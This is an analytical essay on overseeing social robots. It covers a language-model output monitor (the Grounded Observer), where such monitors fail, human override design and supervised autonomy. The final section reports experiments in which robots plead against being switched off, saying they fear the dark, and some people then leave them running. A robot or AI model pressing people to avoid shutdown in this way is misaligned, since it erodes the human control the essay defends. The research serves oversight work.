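Taken literally, this condition is too strict for a talking robot. It is easier to meet in a kitchen, where the stove stays in place, than in a conversation with a child, who may burst into tears after "Sleep well". If a crying child counts as an unacceptable state, the condition would forbid "Sleep well" and every alternative, including silence, because the child might cry after any of them. A designer therefore has to define acceptable states mostly by the robot's own conduct, or settle for actions that will probably turn out well.

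### How the Grounded Observer works

The *Grounded Observer* is an attempt to approximate this scheme with a language model. A *base model*, which is not assumed to respect any limits, proposes an utterance. An *observer* checks the proposal against written constraints before the robot speaks.

Checking starts with small programs that estimate such things as the length of the reply, its tone, or how frustrated the user seems. Each constraint, which Ramnauth and colleagues call an *overlay*, is a rule about these estimates. In one of their examples, a reply to a frustrated user must have an empathy score of at least 0.50. A reply that scores 0.21 falls short by 0.29, and one that scores 0.47 falls short by 0.03.

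Each overlay also has a tolerance. If it is 0.05, the robot speaks the 0.47 reply and the observer adds a note to include slightly more acknowledgement next time, but if it is 0.01, the observer rejects both replies. A designer can therefore enforce a ban on sexual content very strictly and a preference for short sentences loosely. With a suitable overlay for sadness, Gabbo's "happy little bot" reply to Joshua would have scored badly, and the robot would not have said it.

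When the observer rejects a response, it sends the base model the reason, and the model generates another. If the responses keep failing, the system can use a fallback written in advance. The designer can also have the system use a fallback when two overlays conflict or when the observer's confidence is low. Fallbacks deserve as much care as the character does, because children will hear them at awkward moments.

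The pure filtering step has a simple formula:

π_O(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · 1[a is allowed in s]

π is the base model's probability of choosing an action, and the last term is 1 for allowed actions and 0 for the rest. If the model would choose among three replies with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the observer rules out the first, the other two get 60% and 40%. The feedback goes further than the formula, because it changes which replies the model proposes.

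Some overlays forbid a behaviour. Others shift the robot from one kind of behaviour to another, such as from giving advice to asking a question, or encourage a behaviour only under certain conditions. Designers can add or remove any overlay without retraining the model.

### Small talk

The researchers had built and used versions of the observer before publishing this formal account. They first applied it to small talk, which language models handle badly because companies train them to be helpful and thorough.

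*More than Chit-Chat* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2024) first measured how language models drift when told to make small talk. Three volunteers held 150 typed conversations with ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and LLaMA-2, each given a one-sentence prompt to be a friendly companion who makes small talk. With each response, the models became wordier, more specific and less coherent, by about 0.1 points on each five-point scale, or nearly a point over a ten-response conversation, but their tone did not drift.

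The observer, a second copy of GPT-3.5, received measurements of each reply's length, tone, specificity and coherence instead of the reply itself. In 50 more conversations with the same volunteers, it passed 106 of 250 replies with a note for the next turn and required a new version of 14. The replies became more like the volunteers' own on all four measures. To save time, the software chose partly at random whether to require a rewrite, so some poor replies got through.

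The researchers then installed the system in Jibo, a research robot. Twenty-five people had three conversations with a prompt-only Jibo and three with the observer version. Twenty-one were dissatisfied with the prompt-only replies, which some called "rambling" or compared to talking to a wall. Twenty-three described the observer version with words like "relevant" and "natural". Another 100 people watched videos of five of these participants and rated the observer version 1.0 to 1.8 points higher on ten-point scales.

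The observer clearly did better than the prompt, but the prompt was weak because it did not mention length. Simply adding "Answer in one or two sentences" might have closed part of the gap.

### Autism therapy at home

*A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small Talk Training for Adults with ASD* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2025) describes a study of the small-talk system in the homes of 25 autistic adults aged 18 to 68, ten of whom lived with caregivers. For about a week, Jibo started several short chats within a daily window the participant had chosen, and gave feedback on the participant's conversational skills after each one. No researcher entered the homes. The robots recorded 2,114 conversations.

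The observer was much busier here than in the typed conversations. Of the 9,870 replies that Jibo gave, 65% needed at least one rewrite, 21% a second and 1% a third, which was the maximum. If the model had simply tried again blindly, with a 65% chance of failing each time, 42% of replies would have needed a second rewrite and 27% a third. So it evidently helped to tell the model what was wrong. (This calculation treats the attempts as independent. Some moments in a conversation are harder than others, so blind retries would probably have done even worse.)

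Most first versions failed because they were too long or too specific. Correcting them made some replies incoherent or too terse, and the second round of rewrites often had to repair these.

Some of the most useful limits governed whether the robot should talk at all. A camera counted the people in the room, and a sound classifier distinguished live conversation from television. If two or more people were present and seemed to be talking, Jibo skipped the planned chat. Ramnauth and colleagues later concluded that doing nothing was often the most important safety behaviour in this deployment.

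Between the first and last sessions, the share of conversations that participants started rose from 34% to 64%, and the share of turns in which they made eye contact rose from 24% to 51%. The study had no control group, so participants may have improved simply because they got used to the robot. No one at home used a version without the observer, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement depended on the observer.

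### De-escalation in schools

Ramnauth's *Building Intelligent Robots for Social Therapy* describes the third deployment, which lasted a month in New York City public schools. Many schools have a quiet room where an adult takes a child who is overwhelmed in class. The RESET system put a robot in such a room to help children from kindergarten to fifth grade calm down and return to their lessons. The robot could offer small talk, breathing exercises, drawing and storytelling, or activities that drew a child's attention to the surroundings.

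Templates supplied the content of these activities, so Ramnauth and colleagues concentrated on timing. Each activity had its own observer, with constraints on factors such as pace. A higher-level observer decided whether the robot should start an activity, switch to another or keep quiet, based on signals such as a long silence, repeated refusals or a fixation on one topic. If a child kept refusing to answer, for example, the robot stopped prompting.

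This arrangement suits children whose state can change within a minute. An open question may interest a child who is calm but overwhelm the same child when upset. A robot that talks less and asks less is often more helpful to an upset child, but most language models do the opposite by default. Sometimes the robot had to interrupt a child who was stuck in a loop, although interrupting is normally rude. The two levels make failures easier to trace, because staff can check whether the robot chose the wrong activity or carried out the right one badly.

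There is little evidence about results. In a résumé, Ramnauth (2026) reports more than 300 interventions, with a way for people to override the robot, and says that children returned to classroom activities better than with baseline methods. Ramnauth does not define "better" or describe the baseline there, so the claim is weak evidence. Ramnauth and colleagues present the three deployments as demonstrations that the approach can work, and accept that they do not prove it superior to other techniques.

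### A slow slide into distress

In the home study, Jibo's turns grew significantly longer from session to session even though the observer checked the length of every reply. The participants' turns grew longer too, so this was probably harmless. But it shows that a limit on each reply does not always prevent a steady change across sessions.

Distress could build in the same way. One volunteer in the small-talk study felt the model was leading the conversation "down a rabbit hole" and amplifying whatever feelings the volunteer expressed. This happened in only a few conversations, which may be why the average tone stayed about the same.

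A filter that checks each reply separately can miss a gradual decline in tone. The small-talk observer scores tone from −1 to +1 and treats a reply as invalid at −0.75 or below. Suppose a child who should be asleep speaks to a robot nine times. The robot's first reply is a cheerful "That was fun, good night!", but each later one is slightly sadder, and the last remarks on how dark and quiet the room will be. If the first reply scores 0.1 and each later one scores 0.1 less, the ninth scores −0.7, so a filter that applies the limit to single replies passes all nine.

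The observer can also check the running average, which is the mean tone of the last four replies, including the proposed one. It does not let this average fall below −0.3. The margin is how far the average is above that limit.

| Turn | Tone of proposed reply | Single-reply filter | Average of last four | Margin | Running check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.2 | Passes | −0.05 | 0.25 | Passes |
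| 5 | −0.3 | Passes | −0.15 | 0.15 | Passes |
| 6 | −0.4 | Passes | −0.25 | 0.05 | Passes |
| 7 | −0.5 | Passes | −0.35 | −0.05 | Rejects |

At turn 7, the reply would need a score of at least −0.3 to pass. If it scores lower, the observer can ask the model for a lighter reply or use the friendly goodbye instead. Ramnauth and colleagues suggest a similar margin for a tutoring program that must not become discouraging, with stricter enforcement as the margin shrinks. They have not yet tested this proposal.

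A check on the direction of change would react sooner. If the observer rejects any reply that scores more than 0.25 below the one three turns earlier, it intervenes at turn 4, when the robot has barely begun to sound sad.

Both checks can raise false alarms, however. Suppose a cheerful chat, with replies at 0.3, turns to the death of the child's hamster, and the robot's tone drops to −0.4 and stays there. The sad replies are appropriate, but the direction check flags the first three and the running average flags them from the fourth onward. If the observer intervenes only when both checks flag the same reply, it does not interrupt the hamster conversation and still stops the bedtime slide at turn 7. Real conversations will be messier than these examples, so a designer would have to tune the thresholds on recordings.

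Ramnauth and colleagues also propose that, before the robot speaks, a second copy of the model could generate a few likely responses from the user, and the observer could reject a reply that often leads to a bad outcome. This might keep the conversation from starting to deteriorate, but each simulated response takes time to generate.

### What a body adds

Unlike a chatbot, which can withdraw a message after a late check, a robot cannot take back what it has said aloud, so the observer must finish checking each reply before the robot starts talking, and the user has to wait. In the home study, the model wrote an average of 1.87 versions of each reply. If each version took a second, the average wait would be just under two seconds and the longest would be four.

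People do not always mind a delayed reply. In the small-talk study, all five people who commented on the prompt-only robot's delay disliked it, using words like "slow", while all six who commented on the observer version's delay liked it, using words like "thoughtful". The numbers are small, and people may have been more forgiving because the observer version's replies were better. In the school setting, Ramnauth and colleagues warn that a late reply can seem dismissive and make an upset child worse. A designer there may prefer a short prewritten sentence to a better one that arrives three seconds later.

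A text filter misses facial expressions, gestures and nonverbal sounds. It would not catch a robot frowning at a candidate's name, or saying "Good night" while it hangs its head, whimpers and reaches for a child's sleeve. In the experiments with Jibo, users noticed when a friendly gaze or upbeat posture clashed with what the robot was saying. Gestures can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the words. In some homes, Jibo turned away from the person because its software mistook a face on television or a reflection in a mirror for the user.

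Regenerating a reply can create a mismatch between the robot's words and its face. If the software chooses a facial expression for the first version and the observer then replaces the words, the face may still show the grin that went with a deleted joke. Liu and colleagues built a robot face that starts to move while the language model is still writing, so it would often show an emotion before anyone could check the complete sentence.

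The obvious remedy is to treat words, voice, face and movement as one action and check them together. An overlay could forbid a broad smile whenever the tone of the words is below −0.3. When the face moves in mid-sentence, there is no finished reply to check, so the software needs a separate limit that acts immediately, like the caps described earlier.

### The observer's own mistakes

The observer in the small-talk system could check only the four measured qualities and whether the reply sounded like an offer of help, so it would have passed a false reply that was short, pleasant and coherent.

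The system's measurements are also only approximate. It scored tone with VADER, a program that relies largely on lists of positive and negative words. VADER would probably score "Don't worry about me, I'll be fine here in the dark" as neutral or positive, although most parents would recognise it as a guilt trip.

Errors can also occur before the observer acts. One participant in the home study told Jibo about feeding his cat, Cheddar, and the robot began asking about cheese. Software that has misunderstood the topic can classify such a question as brief, friendly and on topic. Eight other users had similar difficulties. The speech recognition sometimes misheard people with unusual pauses or intonation because its developers had trained it largely on non-autistic speakers, so the system was least reliable for some of the people it was meant to help.

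Ramnauth and colleagues suggest having several specialised observers judge each reply independently and treating disagreement as a warning. The robot could then ask a question or admit that it isn't sure. This should help with ambiguous cases, but if all the observers rely on the same faulty transcript, they will agree on the wrong judgement.

For these reasons, the framework gives no absolute guarantee. Proving that a robot arm will avoid a stove requires knowing where the arm and the stove are. An equivalent proof for a conversation would require reliable measurements of mood and intent, correct predictions of how people respond, and a complete list of what is unacceptable, and designers have none of these. In *Designing, Developing, & Deploying Social Robots for Therapy*, Ramnauth (2025) wrote that the observer had "enabled behavioral guarantees" in several deployments. The 2026 paper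 more cautiously describes limits that the observer can approximate and people can audit.

Better language models might make the observer unnecessary. The deployments used models older than GPT-4o, and the results from *LUDIUS* suggest that newer ones follow explicit rules much more reliably. Ramnauth and colleagues expect the observer to remain necessary, because a more capable model can do more things that somebody has to limit. I think better models probably will remove the need for an observer to limit wordiness, which a current model with a decent prompt may well avoid unaided. They are less likely to remove it when a child has gone silent or the room is full of guests, because even a better model needs sensors to detect these situations. A maker who wants to be sure that the robot stays quiet would be wise to put that rule in separate software.

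## How a human can override the robot

Even a good observer program makes mistakes, and it cannot stop a motor that is already swinging an arm. In both cases, a person has to step in. An *override* is any human action that takes precedence over what the robot's software would otherwise do or express. An override can change at least six things, and each change can leave something else running.

| Override | What it changes | What can carry on |
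|---|---|---|
| Stop movement | The motors halt | Speech, the face and the emotion behind them |
| Stop speech | The voice goes quiet | The face, gestures and the next sentence |
| Replace an utterance | The robot speaks other words | The expression chosen for the old words |
| Freeze or reset the emotional state | The emotion stays where it is or returns to neutral | Movement, speech and whatever caused the emotion |
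| Change the personality settings | Later reactions | The current emotion and mood |
| Cut power | All activity ends | Stored memories and settings |

Suppose a small robot on wheels uses the spring equation of Burns and Kuchenbecker at the middle setting described earlier. A child scolds it, which pushes its valence down as strongly as a stroke would push it up, and the robot rolls after her with a frown. Four seconds after the scolding, when valence is at its lowest (about −44), her father presses a button that stops the wheels. The frown stays because the button acts only on the motors. Valence is still −25 six seconds later and takes another ten seconds to reach −4. The child may well conclude that her father hurt the robot's feelings.

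If he had frozen the emotional state at that moment, the frown would have stayed at −44 until somebody unfroze it. A reset to neutral works better, but like a cap, it must also set the valence's speed to zero. If he resets the robot one second after the scolding and the software sets only the valence to zero, the imaginary weight keeps moving downwards and valence sinks again, to about −26, over the next four seconds.

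Stopping speech can also cause problems. If a robot is saying "It's fine to be angry, but don't hit your sister" and someone mutes it after "angry", the child hears that anger is fine but misses the instruction not to hit.

### Obeying as a motive

ROBIN, the humanoid in Kaiserslautern, has a form of override in its ranked list of motives. Paplu and colleagues put "Obey Humans" at the top, both to follow Isaac Asimov's fictional second law of robotics and in case someone has to control the robot manually. While this motive is active, it inhibits all the others.

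Because valence follows the active motive, a command also affects ROBIN's emotion. It gives valence a new target but leaves arousal alone.

Paplu and colleagues give no rule for how satisfied the robot is when it obeys, so this example assumes a satisfaction of 0.8. It also assumes that valence moves by 0.1 per update. A child steps right up to ROBIN, which becomes afraid, and an operator orders the robot to hold still. The child stays where she is, so arousal falls at its usual rate.

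| Updates after the command | Valence | Arousal | Emotion word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | Afraid |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | Annoyed |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0 | Miserable |
| 6 | 0.1 | −0.5 | Sleepy |
| 13 | 0.8 | −1.0 | Calm |

ROBIN obeys immediately, but it looks annoyed and then miserable before becoming calm, which an onlooker could easily mistake for resentment of the order. If the satisfaction of obeying were −0.5, the robot would end up bored. An engineer could avoid both problems by giving the motive a fixed neutral expression while a command is in force.

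Ordering ROBIN to hold still also suppresses its self-preservation motive, which normally makes it draw attention to the danger when somebody comes too close, until the person moves away. The operator may not realise that the command turns off this warning.

"Obey Humans" also does not specify which humans, so in the published description a visitor's command counts as much as the operator's. Neither can command the robot by voice, because this version of ROBIN cannot use audio. It recognises even a returned greeting by the person's hand gestures.

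### Locking an emotion

The R2-D2 Vocalizer, a hobbyist sound system that imitates the *Star Wars* robot, has a more direct control, a setting called the "Personality Chip Override" that locks its emotions in place. The system tracks happiness, sadness, anger and fear, and mixes them, so that happiness with anger sounds sassy and happiness with fear sounds excited. According to Human Cyborg Relations' *Emotions*, a page of the project's documentation, each stimulus shifts the emotional state, which otherwise drifts back towards neutral. When the override is on, neither time nor new stimuli change the emotions.

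Despite its name, the setting fixes the robot's simulated emotion and leaves its personality unchanged. It would suit a stage show, where a technician wants R2-D2 to stay cheerful through a scene however the audience reacts. In a home, someone might lock the robot while it is sad, and it would then stay sad for as long as the lock lasts. A lock for ordinary users should therefore reset the emotion first or let them choose which one to hold. People may also find a long lock strange, since a robot locked in a cheerful state would respond to news of a broken leg as cheerfully as to news of a birthday.

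### A person behind every response

In a *Wizard of Oz* set-up, a hidden person controls a robot that users believe is autonomous. The operator, or "wizard", presses a button for each sentence and gesture. The robot does nothing without a button press, so the operator has complete control over its conduct.

Therapists have relied on it heavily. *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* (2025) reports that most robot therapies for the mental health of neurodivergent children still work this way, and that the cost and time involved make the method unsustainable. A related field shows a more mixed picture. *Social robots in cognitive and speech rehabilitation for children with cerebral palsy*, a review, counts ten interventions that therapists led, nine in which therapists set the goals and the robot ran some exercises alone, and two that were fully autonomous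 or did not specify. (The therapist-led group includes robots that followed a fixed script, so not all ten had a wizard.)

*Affective and Engagement Issues in the Conception and Assessment*, a study of movement therapy for people with dementia, found that Wizard-of-Oz control produced natural and timely responses but required the operator to pay sustained attention and know well where every button was. The operator had developed the control software, and the researchers expected anyone else to need extensive training. They suggested linking some behaviours so that one press would trigger several.

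A nurse running a session alone can hardly watch the patient while searching for the right button. She may also trigger a response too late, and a sympathetic "oh no" that arrives five seconds late can be worse than none. So researchers have looked for ways to let the robot handle routine behaviour while a person can still override it.

### Supervised autonomy

Researchers use the term *supervised autonomy* for two arrangements. The operator may set goals and leave the robot to work towards them, or the robot may propose each action and give the operator a chance to change or cancel it.

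*A platform-independent robot control architecture for multiple therapeutic scenarios* (Cao, Gómez Esteban et al., 2016) describes a goal-based architecture for therapy robots. The therapist uses a supervision interface to select a scenario, such as practising taking turns, watch the robot, and interrupt it if necessary.

Between those interventions, the software works in steps. It first interprets the sensor data as events, such as a touch, and estimates how engaged the child is. Three modules then generate behaviour in parallel:

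- The reactive module makes the robot look alive and attentive.
- The deliberation module follows the scenario, or tries to win back a child who has lost interest.
- The emotion module expresses the robot's current simulated emotion.

A self-monitoring module checks the three behaviours against technical and ethical rules. The software then merges them into one, adjusts the result to the robot's personality, mood and emotion, and translates it into movements for the particular robot. Cao and colleagues planned to use the same controller on Nao, a small humanoid, and Probo, a robot with a more animal-like body.

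If a child pushes the robot in the middle of a game, the reactive module might produce a flinch, the emotion module a sad face, and the deliberation module "Your turn". Each may be acceptable alone, but the combination could look like a reproach. Cao and colleagues describe software that applies the rules before it merges the behaviours and adds the influence of mood, so the therapist may be the first to see the combination. She can interrupt the robot, but Cao and colleagues do not specify whether an interruption also resets the emotion. If it doesn't, the robot could resume the game still looking sad.

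Their paper describes a design and reports no results from users. They intended to test the design in autism therapy and compare it with Wizard of Oz control. The work was part of DREAM, a European project on robot-enhanced therapy for autistic children.

Another design from the project lets therapists configure the robot's reactions for each child in advance, because some children should not see a negative response when they push the robot (*A multilayer reactive system for robots interacting with children with autism*, 2016). The paper calls full autonomy unrealistic, though it was published years before robots could use language models to converse. In *DREAM Lite* (2021), Mazel and Matu describe adapting the project's protocols for everyday settings outside the research trials, where clinicians carried out a new study.

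### Three seconds to object

Emmanuel Senft developed SPARC ("Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies"), the arrangement in which the robot proposes each action. The robot learns from the supervisor's choices, so its proposals should improve and need fewer corrections. Senft also worked on DREAM and, like Cao, contributed to *The DREAM Dataset* by Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues (2020).

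In *SPARC*, Senft, Baxter and colleagues measured how often people intervened. Ten members of a robotics research group each supervised a Nao for two ten-minute sessions while it helped a "child" sort pictures into happy and sad ones. A second Nao played the child so that everyone faced the same behaviour, including occasional outbursts of frustration if the first Nao encouraged it too much.

The helper could prompt or praise the child, respond supportively to a mistake, or wait. It proposed an action two seconds after each of the child's moves, or after five seconds of inactivity. A screen showed the action's name and a countdown. The robot carried out the action after three seconds unless the supervisor picked a different one.

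In one session the robot learned from these choices, and in the other it proposed actions at random. Half of the comparison below is therefore between people new to the task, and half between people in their second session. Workload ratings run from 1 to 7, and higher numbers mean lighter work.

| | Actions the supervisor changed: learning robot, random robot | Lightness of workload: learning robot, random robot |
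|---|---|---|
| First session | 31%, 50% | 4.6, 3.8 |
| Second session | 46%, 68% | 5.4, 3.6 |

In both sessions, the share of actions that supervisors changed was about 20 percentage points lower with the learning robot than with the random robot, and the simulated child did about equally well with either. Workload also appeared lower with the learning robot, but this result is less certain, as the difference was clear only among people who began with the random robot.

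The random robot is a weaker baseline than a robot with a few sensible hand-written rules would have been. If exactly one of the four actions were right each time, random proposals would be wrong 75% of the time, and experienced supervisors rejected nearly that many. The supervisors were also roboticists, who knew what to expect from such a system, and none of them was responsible for a real child.

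A supervisor who corrects the robot less often does not necessarily watch it less, as Senft and colleagues also acknowledge. If the child did nothing, a proposal would run every eight seconds, or 75 times in a session. The supervisor would have to read all 75, whether they changed 31% of them (about 23) or 68% (about 51).

Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues later used the method in schools, in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*. Seventy-five children aged eight to ten played a game about food chains, in which they had to keep ten animals alive. With 25 of the children, a teacher supervised the robot through a tablet. The robot began with no behaviour of its own, and the teacher selected its first actions. It soon made suggestions, and again carried out any that the teacher did not cancel within a short delay. In one session the teacher accepted a suggestion 16.9 seconds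 into a round and replaced the next one less than four seconds later. The robot learned only from the replacement.

Another 25 children played with the trained robot after the teacher had stopped supervising it, and the last 25 played with a robot that only explained the game. The unsupervised robot timed each kind of action much as the teacher had, but it congratulated, encouraged and reminded children of the rules at different rates than she had. A robot can therefore learn a teacher's timing without matching how often she takes each action, so anyone who hands over control should check both.

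The children's test scores improved by similar amounts in all three groups, so the tutoring did not measurably help them learn. Every session also had the same teacher, and another teacher might have found the system harder to steer. *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) used a separate robot-teaching task to compare SPARC with interactive reinforcement learning, in which a person rewards the robot's actions. The robot learned more safely and quickly with SPARC, which did not give the person a high workload.

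Under SPARC, the robot carries out each proposed action unless the supervisor cancels it. This saves her effort, but unsuitable actions can get through when she looks away. If 4 of the 75 proposals in a session are unsuitable and she misses a fifth of all proposals, about one unsuitable action gets through per session. The risk may grow as the robot improves, since a supervisor who has approved 50 good proposals in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. A cautious designer could let praise go ahead by default but require the supervisor's approval for anything that might upset a child, such as a sad expression or a remark about a mistake.

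Requiring approval works badly for quick emotional reactions, whether the robot treats no reply as a yes or a no. A three-second wait for permission is too long for a flinch, and the robot face built by Liu and colleagues starts to move in under a second. Therapists can control such fast displays only by setting them in advance, as with the configurable reaction to a push, or by stopping them once they have begun. A robot with strong simulated emotions therefore needs both preset limits and a person who can interrupt it.

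### What a working override needs

NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* describes a humanoid robot that fell onto its back during a demonstration at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026 and thrashed its arms and legs, reportedly after its remote-control connection failed. Several engineers tried to restrain it and seemed unable to power it down at once.

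The cause is uncertain. РИА Новости's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026), from the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, relies on a video report from the Chinese portal Cnwest. The article confirms that the robot rolled about on the floor and that staff failed to calm it, but does not mention a lost connection. Mala Bhargava, in a column for Mint, adds that staff had to pin the robot down to switch it off. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) cites technical failures, but it is an AI-generated summary that merges several incidents. None of these accounts comes from the robot's maker.

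Nothing in the accounts suggests that the robot was simulating an emotion, although viewers compared its thrashing to a toddler's tantrum. Resetting a simulated emotion would not have helped anyway, because the motors were the problem. The staff needed to stop the robot's movement or cut its power.

An override needs someone with the authority to use it. That was apparently no problem in Beijing, where the robot's own staff rushed in. In a care home at night, however, an assistant may hesitate to stop a robot that a therapist set up. Makers and managers can address this beforehand by telling everyone on duty that they may stop the robot without asking.

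The person also needs to be warned in time to act. The thrashing was obvious, but the robot was already on the floor by then. If a lost connection was the cause, the robot's software could have detected it much sooner. For example, a remote control can send a short signal ten times a second, and the robot can stop if it receives nothing for half a second. The warning signs are subtler with emotional behaviour, so the software has to alert the person to them. *Preclinical evaluation of a safety-aware multimodal robotic pipeline for human–robot interaction* describes a stroke rehabilitation robot that alerts the therapist when a patient asks for help, feels unwell, refuses repeatedly or tells it to stop.

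The control must work even if the robot does not understand speech. A child may mumble, a person who has had a stroke may be unable to speak, and ROBIN could not use audio. Bhargava argues for a hardware switch that cuts power to movement without relying on a voice command, an app or a network. The Beijing case supports her argument, because if the connection had failed, a stop command sent through it would have failed too. The switch must also be within reach. In Beijing, a switch on the robot's back would have been underneath it, and reaching for one on its chest would have meant leaning over the flailing arms. A separate wireless stop button is safer to use, provided that the robot also stops when it loses contact with the button.

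eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns* describes a similar case, in which a humanoid performing at a university pulled a student into an embrace until staff separated them. She was unhurt. The robot's supplier blamed possible signal interference at a venue with many drones. A frail person living alone with a robot has nobody to intervene in this way.

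When a human stops the robot, it needs to enter a safe state. Cutting power works for a humanoid lying on its back, but a standing 70-kilogram one would collapse, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. It should crouch or sit before relaxing its motors, with a full power cut only if that fails. The face and voice need a safe state too. If a Nao goes limp mid-sentence with a look of terror, a child may think it has died. It would be better for the robot to show a neutral face, say a prewritten "I'm taking a break" and then stay silent.

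Finally, the robot needs rules for returning to autonomy. When a lost connection comes back, the robot should stay in its safe state until an authorised person restarts it, because someone may still be kneeling beside it. In the stroke system, the therapist decides whether to continue, repeat, adapt or end the session. A robot with simulated emotions also needs a rule for which emotion it resumes with. If it stopped while simulating anger, it should normally restart from neutral, but a therapist can choose to keep the anger when continuing an exercise about it.

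### Who may override whom

All of this assumes that the people around the robot agree. Suppose a man with mild dementia has a companion robot that invites him to exercise each morning. One day he tells it to be quiet. His daughter, who arranged the exercises, wants the robot to keep encouraging him, and the maker has set it to ask at least three times. ROBIN's rule of obeying humans cannot settle this, because all three instructions come from humans. If the robot followed the latest command, he and his daughter could keep reversing each other's instructions.

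A workable rule gives more people the power to stop the robot than to start it or change its settings. The man can silence it at once, since it is in his home and talking to him. His daughter can learn that he skipped the exercises and talk to him about it, but she cannot make the robot start again over his objection. The maker can set limits that neither of them can remove, such as a maximum volume, but has no good reason to overrule a request for silence.

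This rule has drawbacks. A child could stop a classroom robot every two minutes for fun, so the teacher would need a way to restart it and eventually to make it ignore his requests. A confused person may also silence an important reminder, such as one to take medicine. In that case the robot can stop talking, as requested, and tell a carer that the reminder was silenced. A stop that prevents physical harm should work for anyone, including a child whose other requests are being ignored.

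Disagreements about character are harder because nobody is in immediate danger and no setting is obviously neutral. If a daughter finds her father's robot upsettingly grumpy but he enjoys it, his preference should usually prevail because he lives with it. With a four-year-old, most families would let the parents decide. Therapy falls between these cases. A therapist may have good reasons for a robot to look sad when a child ignores it, and can reasonably keep that setting if the child dislikes it, but should turn it off if the child becomes distressed.

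Unusually, the maker can change the robot remotely, and an update can alter its personality overnight in thousands of homes. Owners therefore need to be able to refuse or postpone personality changes, while the maker keeps the power to correct faults that could hurt somebody. These two kinds of update are not always easy to separate, since a maker could present a change that makes the robot clingier as a bug fix.

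### The hidden operator

Wizard of Oz control of a therapy robot raises an ethical objection that a stop button does not, because the patient believes the robot is listening and responding when a person is doing both. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018) describes these robots as usually controlled by an operator "unbeknownst to the patient".

Defenders can reply that hiding the operator helps the child. A human operator is likely to notice a child's distress sooner than the software would, and a child who knows about the operator may talk to the adult instead of the robot, which would defeat the purpose of using one. Many therapists use puppets, and few people regard that as a lie.

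A robot with a hidden operator is less like a puppet than it seems, because a child can usually see the puppeteer. More importantly, people confide in machines partly because they think nobody is there. If a girl tells a robot that she is afraid of her stepfather, and a technician she has never met hears it, the set-up has misled her about who knows her secret. The technician may then have to act on what she said, which she could not have expected. A therapist who sits in the room and openly operates the robot avoids most of this problem.

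Hiding the operator also weakens the user's control. A patient who thinks the robot is autonomous will try to persuade the robot, without knowing that he could ask a person to stop. Supervised autonomy does not solve this problem and may make the truth harder to explain, since some sentences come from the software, some from the operator, and some from the software with the operator's silent consent.

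A short explanation would deal with most of the objection. Before the first session, staff can tell adults and the parents of young children that a person may watch, listen and choose what the robot says. They can tell a child that "Anna helps the robot". This may make the robot seem less magical, though children happily play with toys they know to be toys. Researchers who need the illusion for a brief experiment have a better case for secrecy, if they explain the set-up afterwards and let participants withdraw their recordings. Secrecy is harder to justify over months of therapy, because by the time the patient learns about the operator, he may have told the robot things he would never have told that person.

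## When displayed emotion makes people reluctant to stop a robot

People can leave a working override unused because the robot's displayed emotion makes them reluctant to use it. Suppose a father reaches for the power button at bedtime and the robot says it is afraid of the dark. He may pause, his daughter may beg him to leave the robot on, and it may run all night.

Researchers have staged this moment in laboratories several times since 2007, in one case with almost exactly those words.

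### A plea during a game of Mastermind

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) used iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a cat-like face that can look happy, surprised, angry or sad. Each participant worked with it for eight minutes to solve Mastermind puzzles. The researchers varied the robot's intelligence by having it suggest good or poor moves, and its agreeableness by having it either ask politely to make a suggestion or insist that it was its turn.

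Written instructions warned participants that they would have to switch the robot off after the game, and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the order to switch it off came over a walkie-talkie, the robot began to beg. The participant, alone with the robot, had to turn a dial to switch it off, and its speech slowed as the dial turned. The table gives the average time in seconds from the order until the robot was off.

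| | Less agreeable | More agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Less intelligent | 11.8 | 17.7 |
| More intelligent | 15.3 | 34.5 |

People took almost three times as long to switch off the intelligent, agreeable robot as the unintelligent, disagreeable one. Turning the dial took only a second or two, so nearly all of that time passed before they began to turn it.

These averages are rough because only eight people met the intelligent, agreeable robot, and their times varied so much that the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 54 seconds. The recorded times also include the time the robot spent begging. Because every robot begged, the experiment cannot show how much difference the begging made.

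All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. According to the paper, they were free to leave it on, and nobody pressed them further after the order to switch it off. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* instead reports that an observing scientist forced them to do it.

### With and without an objection

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) made the missing comparison in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week of activities and then answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. About half had a social conversation, in which Nao joked that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself and said it was looking forward to its birthday. The others had a functional one, in which Nao only recorded each answer and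 moved on.

Afterwards, a voice over the loudspeakers told participants that saving the data might take a while and that they could switch off the robot if they liked. With about half of each group, Nao then cried "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared of staying in the dark. It said nothing to the others.

Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Whether the earlier conversation had been social or functional did not significantly affect this choice.

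The 14 people who left Nao on could give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had a free choice, two were curious whether it would continue the interaction, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by what it said.

Horstmann and colleagues also timed the people who did switch Nao off, starting the clock only once the voice or the robot had finished speaking. These are the averages in seconds:

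| | Nao objected | Nao said nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Social conversation | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| Functional conversation | 14.4 | 4.3 |

The researchers had expected people to hesitate longest when a sociable robot objected. Instead, they hesitated longest when a businesslike one did.

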